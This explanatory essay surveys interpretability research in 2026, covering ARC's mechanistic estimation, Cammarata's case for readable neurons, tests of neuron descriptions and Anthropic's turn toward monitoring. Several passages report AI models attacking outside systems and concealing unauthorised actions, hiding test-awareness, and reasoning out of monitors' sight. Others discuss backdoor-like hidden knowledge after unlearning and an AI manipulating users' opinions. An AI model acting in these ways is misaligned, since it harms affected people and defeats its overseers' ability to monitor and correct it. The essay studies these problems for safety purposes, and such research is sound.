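The pipeline that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to build depends on estimating a model's risk of catastrophe from its structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how this could work. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold on one input in 10<sup>18</sup>. Random testing would need about 10<sup>18</sup> inputs to estimate that probability, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

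The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single hidden trigger caused all three, a catastrophe would occur on one input in a million, a trillion times as often as estimated. ARC therefore needs an account of how the parts of a network depend on one another, not only a list of what each part does.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets a "mechanistic" algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. Sampling N random runs gives an expected squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the output. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but it roughly means that the algorithm never relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

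Suppose a network has 20 on–off inputs, and structural analysis suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries 100 input combinations and gets 1 every time. A pollster would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 results but keep its prediction of 0 for the other million or so combinations, giving an average of about 0.0001. Even if the true average is 1, the mechanistic estimate can't reach it without an explanation of why the outputs are 1. This restriction makes sense when the network might be behaving well only because someone is testing it, though it seems perverse otherwise.

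ARC has an algorithm for wide networks with random weights that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and other statistics of each layer in turn. For example, if z follows a standard normal distribution, the average of relu(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging relu(z) over 10,000 random values of z would typically give an error of about 0.006.

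*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in May 2026, reports experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as a million random runs, it sometimes estimated the probability of a one-in-100-million event to within 30%.

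Trained networks are much harder, because training creates the kinds of dependence that the algorithm ignores. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that matching random sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained models, would be "a major research breakthrough". *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks, but the May 2026 algorithm relies on random weights, and leading models have trillions of parameters.

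ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimates could always do strictly better than sampling. Some did, including estimates of how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. But on 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample and the disproof. The matching sampling principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates do as well as sampling, is still open.

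In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes the programme as two bets. He thinks the first, that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. A 10% chance may well justify the work, since he also sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down by then, but it is too low for anyone to rely on having ARC's method available.

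### What theory can replace

Theory now lets researchers choose a learning rate without trial and error on large models and without studying components. It mostly supports interpretability when the goal is to explain what a particular model does. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions and that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network. Simon and colleagues want theorists to work out when such assumptions hold and why training would make them true. They compare this to how evolution explains why organisms have the organs that anatomists find. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific findings to explain, such as induction heads or the circle method for modular addition.

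Theory may also show that examining a finished network is sometimes hopeless. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns nothing useful beyond what its inputs and outputs show. Winer points out that someone could scramble a network's weights in the same way. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it. The possibility of scrambling is a strong argument against relying on finished weights in the worst case, but ordinary training does not deliberately scramble weights, and researchers have explained parts of many finished networks.

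ARC's programme comes closest to removing the need for people to study a network's components, but it still relies on the network's internal structure. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, describes ARC's hope as a single explanation with about a trillion parameters for a network with a trillion parameters. No person could read it, but an algorithm could use it to answer questions. The summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. If the programme succeeded, it would therefore support the claim that trust depends on a network's internal structure, but refute the claim that people must understand that structure.

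### If AI systems develop the theory

Simon and colleagues defend human work on theory against some sceptics who think it is pointless because AI will understand itself before people do. They argue that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from experts working with AI, and that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems.

The prediction about experts has been only partly right. Resolution's researcher worked with agents to write a 112-page plan before other agents carried it out, and ARC's researchers posed the conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved. But AI did much of the difficult work in both cases. The argument about oversight is stronger, because a developer who can't follow a theory has to trust the system that produced it.

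Computer-checked proofs reduce that problem, because nobody has to read 600,000 lines of code to know that a theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to check that the theorem is about the right thing. A proof that a model will almost never cause a catastrophe is of little use if the definition of catastrophe is wrong.

Winer describes two approaches that ARC might use. With corrigibility, an AI leaves hard questions to the user's future self. With indirect normativity, it acts on its best guess about what an idealised version of the user would want. In both cases the AI could cheat by changing the user's opinions instead of improving the user's life, so theorists need a precise way to tell these apart. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Theorists who study agents and goals work on this problem, mostly without studying neural networks. A complete account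 of every circuit in a model would not solve it, because the account would describe what the model does, not what people should want it to do.

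## The renewed case for readable neurons and Anthropic's change of priorities, October to December 2026

While theorists were looking for laws that hold regardless of what individual neurons do, Nick Cammarata was reading neurons one at a time and coming to think that most of them make sense. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped write *Zoom In* at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. But in December Anthropic's interpretability team, which for years had been one of the main groups trying to understand networks completely, explained why it had turned from that goal to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

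### Why Cammarata thinks researchers gave up on neurons too soon

Cammarata describes two ways to do mechanistic interpretability. One is to study the network itself by examining its neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them and testing explanations by experiment. He calls this "rapid normal science", after the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for the steady puzzle-solving a field does once it agrees on what it is studying. The other way is to start from a list of features researchers suppose the network has, and train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to extract them.

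The field began by studying neurons directly and fell back on extracting substitutes because neurons looked like useless parts. If the superposition hypothesis is right, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, so researchers have to untangle the network before they can start ordinary science, and they end up studying an approximation. According to Cammarata, a field that doesn't trust its parts works on ever more sophisticated ways to extract substitutes and usually ignores the original.

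Cammarata thinks the examples that caused this distrust were misreadings. The most famous was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he now takes it for a detector of a V shape that cats and cars share. This reading is testable, because plain V shapes should activate the neuron, and cats and cars without the V should not. It also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

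The other example was InceptionV1's car feature, which the network spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit, and to his knowledge nobody has published one. If he is right, the standard illustration of superposition in a real network was a mistake. But superposition had other support, including the toy networks that store five features in two dimensions.

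Another result on InceptionV1 is harder to fit into his account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders filled gaps in the known set of early-layer curve detectors by finding ones that were not apparent in any single neuron. The autoencoders also split some neurons with several meanings into simpler features. The new curve detectors may be fairly orderly combinations of neurons, since a curve at an angle between the ones two neurons detect would partly activate both. But someone who examined only single neurons would still miss them. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

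Cammarata's best evidence comes from networks he trained himself. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He blames faults in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding later improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He finds 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version easy to interpret.

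He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, for which the two theories predict different results. If networks put unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata instead found that smaller versions had coarser concepts. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for particular kinds. But an image classifier has far fewer concepts than a language model, so it may never have run short of neurons as the theory requires.

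### From 2% of neurons to 90%

Neurons in language models had looked even harder to interpret than those in image classifiers. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. In the same year, a rater scoring neurons for Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

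In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He counts poles because each neuron in such a model can be strongly active in two directions. The neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and its activation is

g·σ(g)·u

where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−g</sup>).

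| g | u | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

The first sum works roughly like a gate, and the sign of the second determines the pole. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the running list that later layers read. The two poles therefore change that list in opposite directions, and they can serve different functions.

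The change from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress, because the models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron all changed. Better tools clearly matter, though. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often active just before the word "boat", but the tool missed this because it covered only the preceding text.

He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron could easily take these for unrelated meanings.

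In the earlier example, training pushes a neuron to be active in two of four contexts. The loss is 0.69 whichever two contexts share the neuron, so the calculation gives no reason to expect them to be related. But if neurons grow outwards from what they already detect, the two contexts will probably be related.

### What he measured and what he conjectures

Cammarata labels the whole essay a working hypothesis, but some parts of it rest on much more than others.

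| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 99–100% of last-layer neurons in the improved InceptionV1 are easy to interpret | A count that relies on a judgement of what is easy to interpret |
| Smaller versions have coarser neurons, not more arbitrary ones | Networks trained over a 300-fold range of sizes |
| No neuron reads the car feature back out of the dog neurons | Re-examination of one circuit |
| About 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | A preliminary audit |
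| Recursive generalisation explains most remaining mixtures | A hypothesis, based on neurons he watched during training |
| The outlook for mechanistic interpretability is far better than he had feared | A forecast |

The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations he includes and on what he counts as one job. For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. When he looked more closely at the strong activations in some sets, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

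Cammarata thinks the exact figure matters little and the reason things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable for someone deciding how to study networks, but less reassuring for a safety inspector. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody understands.

Cammarata gives automated research a large role because the network has too many neurons for one person to study. At ten minutes per neuron, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 137 years to get through Qwen3-32B. He wants AI agents to run the experiments that test explanations, and they can start on the network at once if its neurons don't have to be untangled first.

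He also says the improved InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, but Craver's warning that misunderstanding can be pleasurable applies here. The claim would be more convincing if he or someone else used that understanding to predict the network's mistakes on unfamiliar pictures.

Even a complete refutation of superposition would not show that neurons are the right parts to study. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways a neuron can have several meanings. In the simplest, the features are orthogonal but don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons, and one feature activates them by (1, 1) and the other by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Adding the neurons' activations recovers the first feature,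 and subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's recovers the other.

### Tests on a newer language model

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more direct test of the claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. They looked for three results that would have counted against the claim: that single neurons rarely have an identifiable role, that their strong activations are too varied to describe briefly, and that descriptions of neurons cannot predict when they are active.

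When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations for every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The strong activations therefore account for most of the model's performance, but a 2.9% rise is not trivial. By the scaling law described earlier, Gopher's loss was only 2.4% higher than Chinchilla's, or 1.3% higher with the corrected constants, yet Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on a broad exam. This comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but a good deal of ability could depend on activations that a short description leaves out.

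Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does in its circuits. They traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons really do have several meanings.

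Agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored.
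- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Even with 95% accuracy, most of the judge's flags can be wrong when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages where it is active and for passages where it isn't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so about 2% of its flags would be right.

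The 73% is more impressive when compared with the 10–20% that Nanda and the Redwood researchers guessed for induction heads in 2023. But the new figure covers only strong activations of one neuron at a time. Replacing every neuron in a model with its description and checking that the model still works is a much harder test.

The third test is probably the best of the three. It checks whether a description lets someone write a more extreme example than any in the original data. The BERT neuron that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe failed a version of this test.

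*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on LessWrong by testingthewaters (2026), praises the work but compares it with the original reasons for taking transformers apart, which were to explain unexpected harmful behaviour and, if possible, to anticipate it in future models. The post also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models with secret architectures, though testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to transfer. The comparison with the original goals is the more serious point, because a description tested on ordinary text could be accurate for years and still give no information about what the neuron does in the first situation where a model has a real chance to cause harm.

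### Neurons as safety tools

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached similar conclusions about neurons in open-weight models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using single neurons for practical work. They chose each neuron based on the passages that activate it most, an automated description of it, and the words its output makes more likely.

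Their neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This resembles DeepMind's earlier result for sparse autoencoders, which did worse than simple probes on the same kind of task. But neurons need neither labels nor a second network. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

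Neurons seem more useful for finding what extra training has changed in a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into the model. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some of these worked like a backdoor, which switches a behaviour on or off in response to a trigger.

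This last finding supports the trust version of the claim. A developer who only asked the retrained model questions about hacking would see low scores and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. But the developer could discover the mistake without understanding the whole model, because comparing neurons before and after training gave good evidence that the knowledge remained.

### Potts, Hilton and Nanda on the essay

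*Media Monitor* mentions one researcher who called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history and another who thought it was the most important AI paper of the year. Other experts were much less impressed. Christopher Potts, the Stanford linguist who had defended interpretability against sceptics a year earlier, said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton objected that it gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

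Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the later paper. He spoke in October, before Tigges and colleagues published measurements that others can try to reproduce. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that the result is not a full solution.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in readable neurons, because they would make it much easier to build the product it wants, which uses interpretability to steer training. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, its chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the evidence, but it makes the results from Anthropic's fellows more valuable, because they come from a different organisation.

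### Labels and computations

Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons whose function he can name, while Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much of the computation people can explain. Someone could name every neuron's function and still be unable to explain most of the computation.

Suppose a network has 20 neurons that each detect one clear property, such as whether a text is in French or mentions money. A later neuron makes the model refuse requests that have certain combinations of these properties. The 20 neurons can be on or off in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations. Someone who knew what each of the 20 neurons detects would know which properties the decision could depend on, but not which combinations lead to a refusal. That information is in the weights and in how the later neuron adds them up.

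The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied would score 100% on Cammarata's kind of count, because every transistor has a clear function as a switch. But knowing that does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

Hilton's low figure also makes more sense given ARC's standard of matching random sampling, which is hard to meet even for tiny trained networks. By that standard, nearly everything about a leading model is unexplained, regardless of what people know about its neurons. Both figures are rough personal estimates, so the difference between them isn't meaningful and 0.01% isn't a measurement.

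Tigges and colleagues go somewhat beyond labels, since a mode describes what makes a neuron active and where its output goes. But that covers only one step before and one step after each neuron. Explaining a model's answer requires following many such steps at once, as in an attribution graph. Readable neurons would make the entries in such a graph more trustworthy, but they wouldn't make the graph smaller.

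The new evidence therefore strengthens the premise that people can understand a network's components. It bears much less on the premise that understanding the components makes the whole network tractable. The unlearning result modestly supports this second premise, because knowledge of single neurons helped to explain something about an entire model.

### What Anthropic's team does now

On 3 December, Lindsey described how the team had moved over the previous year from trying to decompose networks completely to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science on how models think and how training generalises to new situations.

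Lindsey's main reason is that safety work now needs interpretability more than it used to. Developers monitor models mostly by reading what the models write, and models are getting better at thinking without writing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, black-box methods will catch fewer problems, and developers will need tools that read activations directly.

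The other pressing demand came from real incidents in which models attacked outside systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has to find out why these incidents happened and explain them to the public. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But in the Mythos 5 case, most of the explanation came from edited transcripts, so this reason is somewhat weaker than the one about monitoring.

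Some of the new work studies models at levels other than single components. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations, but the reward doesn't require it to be true or easy to read.

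Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents with the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

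The team has also improved the method that revealed the J-space. The original gives every position in a text equal weight in its average, although some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group and learns how much weight each should have. Suppose nine groups give an effect of 2 and a noisy tenth gives −13. The plain average is 0.5, but without the noisy group it is 2. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard bad groups in this way. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

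Neither tool depends on a complete list of a network's parts. Both give researchers something they can read within minutes, but do not show exactly how the network produced it.

### Whether full understanding is impossible, unnecessary or too slow

Anthropic's change of priorities is weak evidence that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey's reasons concern new needs, not a proof or an experiment showing that the old programme could not succeed. A team would probably make the same change whether it thought the goal was impossible or ten years away, so an outsider cannot tell from the change alone which is true. The change was also not a judgment on readable neurons, since it had been under way for most of a year before Cammarata's essay appeared.

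Anthropic's change of priorities suggests that some important jobs don't require full understanding. With a partial view of a model, researchers can catch its unspoken belief that it is being tested, or find the cause of an attack. But Lindsey's argument about monitoring implies that looking inside is becoming more necessary as written reasoning becomes less informative. And a monitor that finds some hidden problems can't guarantee that there are no others, which is why researchers wanted a complete account.

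"Too slow" is the explanation that fits best. Eighteen months from the announcement is June 2028, at least a year and a half before the date by which Amodei was willing to bet on having his brain scan for AI. Anthropic's 2027 goal for detecting model problems falls within those eighteen months, and better monitoring is a more direct way to pursue it than listing every component. A team that expected a complete account of its models by mid-2028 would have had little reason to change course.

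If Cammarata's results mean that researchers no longer have to train a dictionary for each new model, agents could describe a model's neurons soon after its training ends. A small group could then keep the ambitious programme going while everyone else works on monitoring. This would speed up the labelling, but researchers would still have to work out most of what Hilton says nobody understands.
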